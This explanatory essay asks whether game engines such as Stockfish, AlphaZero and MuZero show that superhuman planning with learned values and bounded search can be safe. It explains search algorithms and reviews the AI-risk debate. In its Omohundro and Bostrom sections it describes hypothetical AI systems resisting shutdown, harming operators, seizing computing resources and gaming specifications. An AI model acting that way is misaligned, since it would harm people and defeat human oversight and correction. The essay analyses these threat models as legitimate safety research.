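# Chess engines, AlphaZero and MuZero as evidence that learned values with bounded search can be safe

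## The argument from game engines and the terms it uses

Chess engines are computer programs that choose chess moves, and the best of them have beaten the best human players for more than two decades. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, and it became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, matched its performance without being given the rules and also learned to play Atari video games. All these programs plan by working out what could follow from a move before making it. None is known to have tried to influence anything outside its game, whether by distracting an opponent, acquiring a faster computer or stopping its operators from switching it off.

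Some writers on the risks of advanced AI take this record as evidence that superhuman planning can be safe, as long as the planner uses a learned estimate of how good each situation is and stops searching at a set limit. Others think the record shows only that a program built solely for chess doesn't do anything else.

### A game with two moves

A very small game can introduce the parts of such a planner. The program goes left or right, its opponent answers up or down, and the game ends. After left, up gives the program a win, worth 1 point, and down gives it a loss, worth 0. After right, either answer gives a draw, worth 0.5. The program should go right, because any competent opponent would answer left with down.

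The program needs a *model* to find this out. A model is whatever a planner uses to predict the result of an action. Here it is the written rules; elsewhere it can be a simulator or a trained network. The program also needs a *value function*, which scores a position by how well things will probably turn out from there. Suppose the program learned its values from games against careless opponents, who responded to left by playing up 60% of the time. It then scores the position after left at 0.6 and the one after right at 0.5.

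*Tree search* is planning by following possible actions and their consequences step by step and comparing the branches. The *search budget* is the limit on that search, measured in time, positions, simulations or, for language models, tokens (small chunks of text). With a budget of two positions, the program examines the positions after left and right, picks left based on the value function, and loses to a good opponent. With six positions, it reaches every ending and picks right, because a good opponent would limit the result of left to 0.

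A *policy* is a function that gives the probability that each available action will be the choice, or will be worth examining. It can reduce the number of positions the program has to search. If the policy directs the search to left and its two endings first, four positions are enough. The score for left drops from 0.6 to 0, the score for right is 0.5, and the program goes right. AlphaZero and its relatives use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree a little at a time. A *simulation* is one pass from the current position to a new position and back, revising the scores on the way.

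The *search space* is every action and situation that a search can represent and consider. In the little game, it consists of seven positions and the moves between them. It does not include the opponent's mood or the computer running the program. A *closed domain* is a task whose model and actions cover only the task itself. Chess is one, and so is work with a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects the steps of a mathematical proof.

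An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training counts reward, such as one game. A system is *myopic* if its designers trained or built it to ignore consequences beyond a short, fixed horizon. That horizon can lie well beyond the next move. As the blog Windows on Theory points out, AlphaZero can sacrifice a queen for a later win, but that win must come in the same game.

A system is *world-directed* when it chooses actions for their effects on people, computers or anything else outside the assigned task. *Specification gaming* is scoring well by the stated measure in a way the designers did not intend. If the designers of the two-move game had rewarded the program for not losing and had allowed it to sit still, sitting still forever would have been specification gaming, but it would not have been world-directed because the program would not have chosen it for any effect outside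 the game.

### Tools, agents and Rybka

The argument goes back to a phone call and emails in the spring of 2011 between Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype. They disagreed about the value of the Singularity Institute, a charity working on AI risk that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky sketched a general AI in a few lines of code. A loop goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, scores the outcome and keeps the action with the best score. The last line reports that action to the user, and nothing in the code carries it out.

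Karnofsky accepted in passing that a program could teach itself superhuman chess by trial and error, because programmers know the rules and can simulate the game. He did not see how the same process could produce general intelligence, since nobody has a perfect simulation of the real world. He added that people had built strong chess programs by writing the right algorithm themselves. Six years later, AlphaZero learned to play strong chess by trial and error. This did not answer his objection about simulating the real world, because AlphaZero also trained on games whose rules its designers could write down.

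Tallinn worried about the prediction function, which he thought hid most of the difficulty, and about how easily someone could add a loop that acts on the output. He suspected that the proposed system either was a narrow AI, safe because it fell below human level at something crucial such as programming or predicting people, or only seemed safe because the two of them were picturing it in a narrow domain. Both suspicions apply almost unchanged to game engines.

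In May of the following year, Karnofsky (2012) turned the sketch into a distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while an agent executes the action. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one. He thought essentially all the software he knew worked this way, including specialized AI such as "Google Search, Siri, Watson, Rybka, etc." Rybka was one of the strongest chess engines at the time. He wrote that describing a program in tool form as "wanting" something was "a category error".

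Rybka, which Karnofsky's essay mentions only in passing, can be either a tool or an agent by his definition. It is a tool when it shows a grandmaster the move it ranks highest, and it becomes an agent when it plays on a chess server, because it then executes what it calculates. Karnofsky allowed for this, noting that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, ran in "agent mode" on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* But the engine runs the same search in both cases and is no more dangerous on the server. So the missing "execute" step can't be the whole reason chess engines are safe, and anyone who wants to use them as a precedent needs another reason.

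Eliezer Yudkowsky, answering for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected to the loop over all possible actions. Google Maps does not check every route. Real planners take shortcuts and return a good answer instead of the best one, and which good answer they return depends on the shortcuts as well as the scoring. In the two-move game, for example, the same value function led to the left move with a budget of two positions and to the right move with a budget of four. Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying a plan makes it much easier to check, since the full reason for a move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, is a tree of billions of possible move sequences.

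### Choosing how to compute

The essayist Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of it is the economic argument that people who check every output are slow and eventually make things worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which humans play with help from engines. At first the humans chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the engine's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

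The other part of the argument bears more directly on search. A program gets better answers when it can choose how to spend its own computation. A neural network can learn which parts of an input to attend to, what to fetch from memory, and how long to keep working on a hard case within its budget. A learning system can also choose which examples to train on, how to design the next network, and which experiments to run in the world. Gwern counts all of these choices as actions, so the best tool ends up with the agency its designers meant to leave out. He sees no natural place for this to stop, because he finds only layers between the core of an algorithm and the far end of its environment, and an algorithm that can model and control more of those layers can do more.

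One of his footnotes, relevant to the idea of a budget, explains that a network trained only to reduce its error will compute for as long as possible on every problem, so designers penalize each extra step.

Gwern raises a worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that software that plans its own search might arrive at a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing the people who could interrupt it. A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, makes the related argument that for almost any goal, the best plan a capable tool can find is to have its owner turn it into an agent with that goal, because the tool is its owner's most effective resource.

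Defenders of bounded planning can accept much of this and still dispute the conclusion. Game engines constantly choose how to spend their computation. They search some lines more deeply, drop others, and decide how much time to spend on each move. The policy in the two-move game made this kind of choice when it sent the search to left first, and the search examined two fewer positions as a result. The policy could do nothing else, because it had only positions to choose from.

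Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) provides terms for this difference. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo (AlphaZero's predecessor), AlphaZero and MuZero as "agentic planners", systems that use a model to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. He adds that a planner's plans may concern only the distribution of its internal resources. AlphaGo lacks "strategic awareness", a model broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people and the real environment. Other writers similarly distinguish two senses of "optimizer", one that solves a stated problem and one that acts to change the world around it.

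Eric Drexler, an engineer, developed the idea of bounded AI furthest. In a talk at EA Global, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI systems as performing tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources". In a long report with the same title (Drexler, 2019), he pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, with agents as one kind of product among many. He also held that a service can draw on broad knowledge of the world and still keep to its task.

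The two camps differ over what the search can represent. Bostrom's plan can only come up if the search can represent "get more computers". A chess engine's search can't, but Gwern's position implies that the systems people most want to build will eventually be able to.

### Four premises and four candidates

The argument from game engines then runs like this:

1. Game engines plan at a superhuman level.
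2. None of them has become world-directed.
3. What kept them safe was a feature of their design.
4. A general system can share that feature.

If all four hold, a general system can plan at a superhuman level without becoming world-directed.

Hardly anyone disputes the engines' skill, but some dispute the language used to describe it. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the claim that an engine is "trying to win". The moves are equally strong under either description. The engines' clean safety record is harder to interpret. A pocket calculator has a clean record too, but nobody finds that reassuring, because a calculator has no way to misbehave. The strength of the engines' record as evidence of safety therefore depends on what produced it.

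The last premise also requires the system to keep the safe feature while being general. Any program can have a limit on computing time, but a program that runs a company could not work with a model that contains only a board.

There are four plausible candidates for the feature, and the simplest is the limited search budget. The engine searches for a set number of seconds or simulations, then plays the best move it has found, so it never searches far enough to find anything strange. If this explanation is right, an engine with far more computing time should be more worrying, and a tight budget should also protect a general system.

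Alternatively, the value function may be harmless in itself. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue this in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, with AlphaZero as their main example. They use "desire" in a thin sense that does not require feelings. AlphaZero's desire is to bring the pieces on a board into a winning position, which is different from a desire to win chess matches. A program with the wider desire, and adequate beliefs about the world, would try to persuade people to play against it. They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behavior across many situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it yields a desire for whatever salad is nearby. AlphaZero's desire yields only narrower ones, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3, so they conclude that no amount of improvement at chess could turn it into a general agent.

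They extend the point to machines that act on the physical world. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to want a clean room, but its actual instructions are closer to "change direction after a bump". They concede that a machine with the broad goal of producing iron from ore would be reckless to build, since it might be harmless only while it knew little. AlphaZero is a poor test of their claim because it lacks both the wider desire and any beliefs about people, and the example can't show which of these absences makes it safe.

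The third candidate is that the engine has neither beliefs about the world outside the game nor any way to act on it, because its model and action set contain only the game. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, defends this view against Stephen Omohundro's warning that even a chess-playing robot could become dangerous. The post argues that an algorithm's goals have meaning only relative to the search space its designers defined, so extra computing power cannot make a chess program act outside the game. It grants that a wider search space changes everything, and warns that nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants is taught chess and kills its opponent.

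A MIRI staff member took a related position in the comments under *Chess bots do not have goals*, arguing that chess systems do pursue goals and are safe because their action space is very small. Someone could list every possible output in advance and check that none of them kills anybody, which is hopeless for a general system. This argument concerns what a system can do, whereas Carlsmith's "strategic awareness" concerns its model of the world. Chess engines are narrow in both respects, but another system might know a great deal about people and be able to do nothing except name a chess move.

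Finally, the engine receives no reward after the game ends. *Chess bots do not have goals* observes that a chess bot does not bait weaker opponents into mistakes or seek out extra games to win, and attributes this to training that never rewarded either behavior. If that is right, training a general system so that nothing after the current task counts might provide similar protection.

An ordinary chess engine has all four features, so watching it play can't separate their effects. Other systems each differ from it in roughly one feature. AlphaZero learns its value function from its own games, and MuZero also learns a model of the game. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, searches for mathematical proofs instead of moves. Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, sends messages to human players, and web agents click buttons on live sites.

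## Stockfish: search over a board it is given

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers have developed since 2008, and it has dominated computer chess championships since 2020. Its source code is public, so anyone can read what its search covers, how it scores a position and when it stops searching. Programmers wrote the rules of chess into it, and it searches only legal moves.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

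Stockfish assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, the same assumption that sent the program right in the two-move game. It therefore follows the *minimax* rule, taking the highest available score at its own turns and assuming the lowest at the opponent's. Suppose it can play A, B or C, the opponent has three replies to each, and the value function scores the nine resulting positions in pawns, where +1 is roughly as good as being a pawn ahead.

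| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Minimax score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +2 | +1 |
| B | −2, +5, +4 | −2 |
| C | +2, +4, +3 | +2 |

B offers the highest single score, +5, but a good opponent would never allow it. The program plays C, which is worth at least +2 against any reply.

*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the same move while evaluating fewer positions. The program first finds that A is worth +1, then looks at the first reply to B and gets −2. It skips the other two replies to B, because the opponent can already limit B to −2, which is worse than A. It then goes on to C and finishes after seven positions instead of nine. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself (+1 here), and beta is the score the opponent can already limit it to (−2). The search drops the rest of a branch once alpha is at least as high as beta.

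How many positions alpha-beta can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. If the program had started with C and looked at the opponent's strongest reply first each time, it would have needed to score only five positions. In a tree with *b* moves at every turn and an even depth of *d* turns, minimax scores *b*^*d* final positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1. With 30 moves at every turn and a depth of eight, that is 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion.

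Engines get a good move order from *iterative deepening*. uChess' *Timing Moves* describes it for an engine called Rival, which searches everything to a depth of two, then starts again to a depth of three, then four, until the time runs out. Each pass produces a list of promising moves for the next one to try first, so the whole series often finishes sooner than a single search to the same depth. The engine also has a move ready whenever someone interrupts it. Stockfish's search code works this way too. If an interruption cuts short a pass in which the engine seems to be losing by force, the code goes back to the move from the last reliable pass.

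When a line reaches its full depth, Stockfish first runs a short extra search, mainly through captures, so that it doesn't score a position halfway through an exchange of queens. Then the value function, which chess programmers call the *evaluation*, gives the position a number.

Deep Blue used the same basic method in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It ran on custom chips that examined about 200 million positions a second, and its engineers wrote the evaluation by hand.

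### From a handwritten evaluation to a network

For its first twelve years, Stockfish also had a handwritten evaluation. Experts expressed chess concepts as formulas, which the developers tuned on Fishtest, a platform where volunteers donate computer time for games between versions of the engine. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network called an NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network starts from basic inputs instead of expert concepts, and it was trained on millions of positions scored by a moderate-depth search. So it learned to quickly estimate the score a longer search would give. It is fast enough for an ordinary processor because each move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine can update its last calculation instead of starting over.

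Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and became much stronger with the network. Stockfish 12, the first release to use it, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. (In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colors.) Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation altogether.

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is the current version. Its developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18 on the Elo scale, the rating system of competitive chess. A player with a 44-point Elo lead is expected to score about 56% of the available points in a match.

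CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was rated 2840 in March, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). The gap is only a rough guide to the difference in strength because, as Stockfish's developers warn, ratings from different pools of opponents are difficult to compare. In a more direct comparison in 2014, Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. He had help from the engine Rybka in two games and an extra pawn in the other two, and he won none.

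Other engines are now close to Stockfish in strength. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the engine Reckless at 4101 and Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. That difference is within the margin of error.

When Stockfish switched to NNUE, its developers replaced a handwritten value function with a learned one and kept the rules, the legal moves and the basic method of search. The engine played better chess and did nothing else new. Learning the values evidently did not make it world-directed, but it can't be what kept the engine safe either, because the handwritten version had the same safety record.

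### How the engine divides its clock

In a tournament, an engine has to divide a limited amount of time among all its moves. According to *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Hyatt was the first to publish on this problem. He observed that grandmasters play familiar openings quickly, spend longest on the moves just after the opening, and speed up toward the end. He also suggested letting a program search longer when its best move turns out to lose material.

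Stockfish's time-management code sets a target and a maximum thinking time before each move. With three minutes for the whole game and no added time per move, the target for the first move is about 4 seconds and the maximum is about 27 seconds. The maximum never exceeds roughly 82.5% of the time left on the clock.

The engine then revises the target as the search proceeds. A falling score can raise the target by up to 68%. The target also rises if the preferred move keeps changing, and falls if the same move has stayed on top for more than eight passes. If 97% of the positions searched follow from a single move, the engine can stop after about two-thirds of the target time. When there is only one legal move, it spends at most half a second, a limit described in a code comment as "for a better viewer experience".

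Stockfish uses what its search has found so far to decide how much more to search. This is a working example of a program governing its own computation, the kind of choice that Gwern counts as an action. If the user switches on "pondering", the engine also searches during the opponent's turn and raises its target thinking time by a quarter.

The arithmetic has failed at least once. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250224-1815* (2025) records a fix for a rare case in which the adjustments had pushed the target above the ceiling. The routine that checks the clock had not stopped the search, because it runs only after a certain number of positions and the search had been unusually slow. The developers added a check against the ceiling after every pass. Before the fix, the bounded search could run past its limit, but it could use the extra time only to search more chess positions, and the likely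 penalty was losing on time.

Stockfish does not control its hardware. Version 17.1 removed an old limit of 1,024 threads, or parallel strands of computation, but the user still sets the number. The search contains no move that requests another processor. A version that had such a move, and whose score improved with more processors, would be a very different program even if it played the same chess.

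### Removing the time limit

Chess players often use engines without a clock. In analysis mode, a player can set up a position and leave the engine searching for hours. The standard protocol connecting engines to chess software has an "infinite" setting for this, which tells the engine to search until it receives the command "stop".

Stockfish responds by searching deeper, which makes its scores more reliable and may change its preferred move. The code sets a maximum depth. An engine that reaches it in this mode stops searching and runs an empty loop until the "stop" command arrives, even though it has a processor to itself and no deadline.

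The same reasoning holds without a search limit. In principle, a program with unlimited time and memory could follow every line of play to checkmate or a draw. It would not need a value function, because the rules of chess would determine the score of every position. It would play perfectly and still output only chess moves, even with neither a search limit nor learned values.

That is strong evidence that the search budget doesn't explain the engines' record. The rules of the game determine which moves an engine can choose from, and the budget affects how good its choice is. In a system whose search space contained harmful plans that took a long time to find, a tight budget might still stop the search before it reached them. We can't test this with Stockfish, because its search space contains no such plans.

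### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known argument that a chess program could be dangerous comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in a March 2008 lecture transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The previous speaker, who discussed the ethics of military robots, had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that a chess robot would also cause trouble unless its designers were very careful.

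He starts by defining an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve it. The system can be made of neural networks, logical rules or anything else.

Next he argues that such a system will come to act as if it were maximizing a *utility function*, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for trips and never end up better off. Competitors can exploit such weaknesses, and Omohundro expects that a system that can modify itself will remove them before they are exploited.

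Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies this to a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, which scores very low, so it adopts the subgoal of staying plugged in. If it believes that its operator will keep trying to unplug it, it also adopts the subgoal of stopping the operator permanently, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

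The other drives follow in the same way. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist an operator who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It would also try to make its search algorithms more efficient, and it would treat any barriers its designers put around its code as problems to solve.

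Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states each drive as an if-then sentence. For example, if a system's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while it is off, then it should try to stay on.

Suppose the robot expects to win six of its ten remaining games, and an operator is walking over to unplug it. Its search contains two actions: continue the current game, which leads to no more wins, or block the operator, which leads to six. The robot therefore blocks the operator. Searching two positions is enough to find this plan, whether the robot learned its values or a programmer wrote them.

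But the calculation depends on three things that the robot has and Stockfish lacks: a model that includes the plug, actions that include blocking the operator, and a score that counts games not yet started. Omohundro builds all three into the example, since his definition mentions actions "in the world" and his utility function counts games won there.

Omohundro defines utility by what the designers want to happen in the world. If the utility function only referred to a counter inside the robot, the robot could increase the counter and never play chess again. His definition removes that incentive to cheat, and it makes everything that affects whether the robot plays relevant to its utility. Stockfish's scores refer to positions on the board in its model, not to a counter of wins or to the world, and the model doesn't include the next game.

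### Whether the program represents being switched off

In a 2018 reply to Omohundro, the Utrecht project Responsible Intelligent Systems makes the preliminary objection that programs have no goals at all. It argues that the designers have the goal of winning at chess, and they write an algorithm that searches a space they have defined. Neural networks and evolutionary methods don't change this, in its view, because they are only other ways of finding good strategies within that space.

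The post then sets this objection aside and accepts that researchers may take the "intentional stance", describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals because the description is useful. Its main argument, that a goal has no meaning outside the search space, does not depend on the objection. A goal defined for chess positions cannot rank the computer being unplugged against it staying plugged in, or a robbed bank against an unrobbed one.

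Stockfish fits the description closely. Its code contains a kind of off switch, a variable named "stop" that the search checks as it runs. When the user sends the stop command, the variable changes, the search ends and the engine reports its best move. But the search tree has no branch in which the command arrives, so the engine never compares being stopped with continuing. The latest version, Stockfish 19, also prints an error message and exits immediately if it receives an invalid position or command.

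The disagreement is therefore about whether the program represents being switched off as something it can predict, score and influence. Omohundro assumes that it does. In the 2008 lecture, he says his reasoning about future self-modification applies to a system with "some ability to model the future effects of its actions", and the shutdown argument needs that ability to extend to being unplugged. The Utrecht author assumes a program with no such representation. Each conclusion follows for the kind of program its author assumes, and every existing chess engine of Stockfish's type is the kind the Utrecht author assumes.

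The post anticipates the reply that someone could extend the search space beyond chess. It calls this begging the question, because the extension adds what makes the program dangerous. That is a fair answer to anyone who worries about Stockfish. But as the drone example showed, the author agrees with Omohundro about a program with the wider search space, and expects it to find the strategies he describes.

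Omohundro does propose that a system could change without outside help by improving itself. Stockfish 14 was at least 400 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, a leading engine of 2016, but people proposed the changes and kept those that won more games in testing. The changes only gave the search better ways of choosing chess moves. This history is evidence that a system can improve at a fixed task without widening its search space. It is little evidence about programs that can edit their own code and choose what to improve, because Stockfish has never been one.

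The two positions also lead to different precautions. Omohundro wants designers to put cooperative goals into the utility function, with laws and enforcement as a second defense. On the Utrecht view, the search space already provides the protection, so the designer's main job is to decide what it contains. This is easy for a chess program because the rules define every legal move.

The post is much less certain about general intelligence. It doubts that there is a good answer to what the search space for human intelligence would be, since that space would have to be infinite in many dimensions at once, including concepts, time and experiences. If we can't say what a general system's search space contains, we can't use its boundaries to show that the system is safe.

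## AlphaZero and KataGo: a value learned from self-play

Stockfish's network learned to evaluate positions from scores that other searches had produced. AlphaZero began by playing random moves and learned its value function entirely from the results of its own games.

AlphaZero's method came from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind (2017) introduced as arguably the strongest Go player in history. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned by imitating thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none. AlphaZero followed within two months with almost the same algorithm, and DeepMind trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind didn't specify what makes a position good for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so they are a better test of the safety of learned values than Stockfish is.

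### One network with two outputs

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a policy and a value. For chess, the input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids showing where each kind of piece is now and was over the previous seven turns, plus the side to move, castling rights, repetitions and move counts. The policy gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The value is a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

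*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists all the knowledge of the game that the designers gave AlphaZero. They gave it the exact rules, which it uses to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. They also gave it the shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum length for a game. The list includes nothing about opponents, computers or people.

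### Monte Carlo tree search

The search that uses these two outputs grows its tree by one position at a time. Each move in the tree carries three numbers. P is the policy's probability for the move, the visit count is the number of simulations that have passed through it, and Q is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule that AlphaGo Zero uses to pick a move at each step of a simulation. It takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

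score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

The total counts visits to all moves available in that position, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favors rarely examined moves. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is large for moves to which the policy assigns high probability and shrinks as the search visits them.

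Suppose c is 1.5, values run from 0 to 1 as in the two-move game, and the search has made 63 visits to two moves.

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.19 | 1.69 |

A has the better average and the policy gives it a higher probability, but the search examines B next because three visits are too few to dismiss B. If both averages stayed the same, the search would visit B 26 times in a row before it returned to A.

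A simulation applies this rule move after move until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. On the opponent's turns, the rule picks the move that looks best for the opponent. The program adds the new position to the tree, and the network evaluates it once, giving its value and the P for each possible next move. The program then goes back up the path, adding one to each visit count and including the new value in each average. If B averaged 0.50 over three visits and the new position after B is worth 0.70, B's average rises to 0.55.

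When the search budget runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. If the budget ran out just after the 26 visits to B, AlphaZero would play A, which would have 60 visits to B's 29.

Stockfish uses minimax, which gives a move the score of the opponent's best reply, while AlphaZero averages its evaluations of the positions it has examined after the move. The average still approaches the minimax score, because the search increasingly visits the strongest replies. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax can carry the largest error to the root of the tree. The errors cancel out only if they differ from one position to the next, which matters for KataGo.

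The bonus for an unvisited move grows with the square root of the total number of visits, so a search that ran forever would eventually try every legal move that the policy gives a nonzero probability. As with Stockfish, extra computing power only lets the search explore more of the game tree.

### Learning from its own games

Self-play starts with a network whose weights are random. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search before every move. During training, it usually picks moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, and it adds noise to the policy so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss from the point of view of the player to move.

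Each position from the game then becomes a lesson for both outputs. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, along with a small penalty on large network weights:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The first term compares the value *v* with the game's result. If the network gave a position 0.8 and the player lost, the error is 1.8 squared, or 3.24, and training lowers the value of similar positions. The second term compares the policy's probabilities *p* with π, the share of visits each move received in the search. In the example above, the policy gave A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the search gave them 67% and 33% of its visits, so training shifts the policy slightly toward A.

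The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so the policy improves by imitating the search. The next search starts from the improved policy and finds still better moves. In its first three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself this way, with 1,600 simulations per move. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training and played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, on thousands of specialized processors.

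The value therefore predicts how games between copies of this program will end. It does not directly predict results against other opponents, and its accuracy is limited by the range of positions the program has encountered.

Search remains important after training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full AlphaGo Zero, searching for five seconds per move, and 3,055 for its network playing the move its policy rated most probable, without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144. An answer to the forum question *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search?* therefore describes the network alone as professional-level but not superhuman.

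### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind first reported AlphaZero's chess results in a December 2017 preprint, which covered a short match. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reported a much longer one. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues write that the journal paper "confirms and updates" the earlier results.

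| | Silver and colleagues, 2017 preprint | Silver and colleagues, 2018 journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |

The second, longer match was a fairer test because Stockfish could decide how to divide its time among moves, which the first match's fixed minute per move had prevented. AlphaZero scored about 57% of the points, down from 64% in the first match. It still beat Stockfish when given only a tenth of the thinking time and searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. These results are from 2018, when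 Stockfish still used a handwritten evaluation.

The matches also happened to test AlphaZero with far more search than it used in training. At 80,000 positions a second, it searches nearly 5 million positions in a minute, about 6,000 times the 800 simulations per move used in training. With the extra search, it simply played better chess. In one match position shown in the journal paper, increasing the search from a hundred simulations to a million changes which pawn move the program chooses.

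### Could more computing power make AlphaGo Zero dangerous?

Eigil Rischel claimed in a thought experiment that no amount of computing power would make AlphaGo Zero turn the world into computers to play better Go. He held that this would be true even if a strategy for doing so exists, such as manipulating people through cleverly chosen Go moves.

Rischel gave two reasons. One is that training pulls the program toward perfect play under the rules, not toward whatever play would lead to better Go in the future. The other is that nothing in the search represents humans or hardware, so the program has no way to learn that they exist. He did not offer this as an argument that general AI is safe.

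The first reason fits the details of the algorithm well. If a strange opening would impress DeepMind's engineers so much that they bought more processors, the search would still find it ordinary, probably weak, and give it few visits, because the search works out consequences from the rules of Go. The policy would then learn to play it less. The result of the game wouldn't favor the opening either, because it depends only on the stones. Even if the new processors made the program stronger next month, that would earn no reward in self-play, since they would help both sides equally and one side's win is the other's loss.

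"Perfect play under the rules" needs a qualification, because the program learns the rules as its designers coded them. During AlphaZero's training, a chess game that passed the maximum length counted as a draw. A losing side that could hold out until the cutoff would gain a half-point that real chess might not give it, and training would reinforce holding out. This would be specification gaming, but the program would still be choosing chess moves for their effect on the recorded result of that game.

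The second reason doesn't depend on what training rewards. One reply to Rischel illustrates it by keeping the task the same and changing the information the program has. Finding the best Go move in a tree is safe. It becomes dangerous if the program has information that someone in the next room will try to switch it off. It threatens humanity's survival if the program has information that more computing power would improve its moves and that people would try to stop it from getting too much. The last two versions resemble Omohundro's chess robot and, like the robot, also need some way to act on their information.

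Another reply is that the trained network might be an inner optimizer, or *mesa-optimizer*, which runs its own search for an objective that may differ from the one its designers trained it on. This is plausible for game networks, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside the network of Leela Chess Zero. An inner optimizer in AlphaGo Zero might, for example, overvalue capturing large groups. But its only information would be the positions of stones and whose turn it is, and its only outputs would be a value and a probability for each move. Training would keep it only if it improved the network's forecasts of moves and results, and knowledge of processors or engineers would improve neither. The objection has much more force against a network that learns from text about the world, because a hidden objective there could concern almost anything.

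The same reply says its author once accepted Gwern's argument that tools gain from becoming agents, but no longer thought it predicted how real systems behave. AlphaGo Zero would gain from more hardware, but its search, like Stockfish's, has no move that requests any. Its designers made the improvements instead. After the three-day run, they trained a network twice as deep for 40 days and got a stronger player. They also used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings to win more games. So the pressure Gwern describes was real, and it worked through people and a tuning program that could adjust only a short list of settings. If designers handed the whole job of improving the player to a planner that could order equipment, Rischel's argument would no longer apply.

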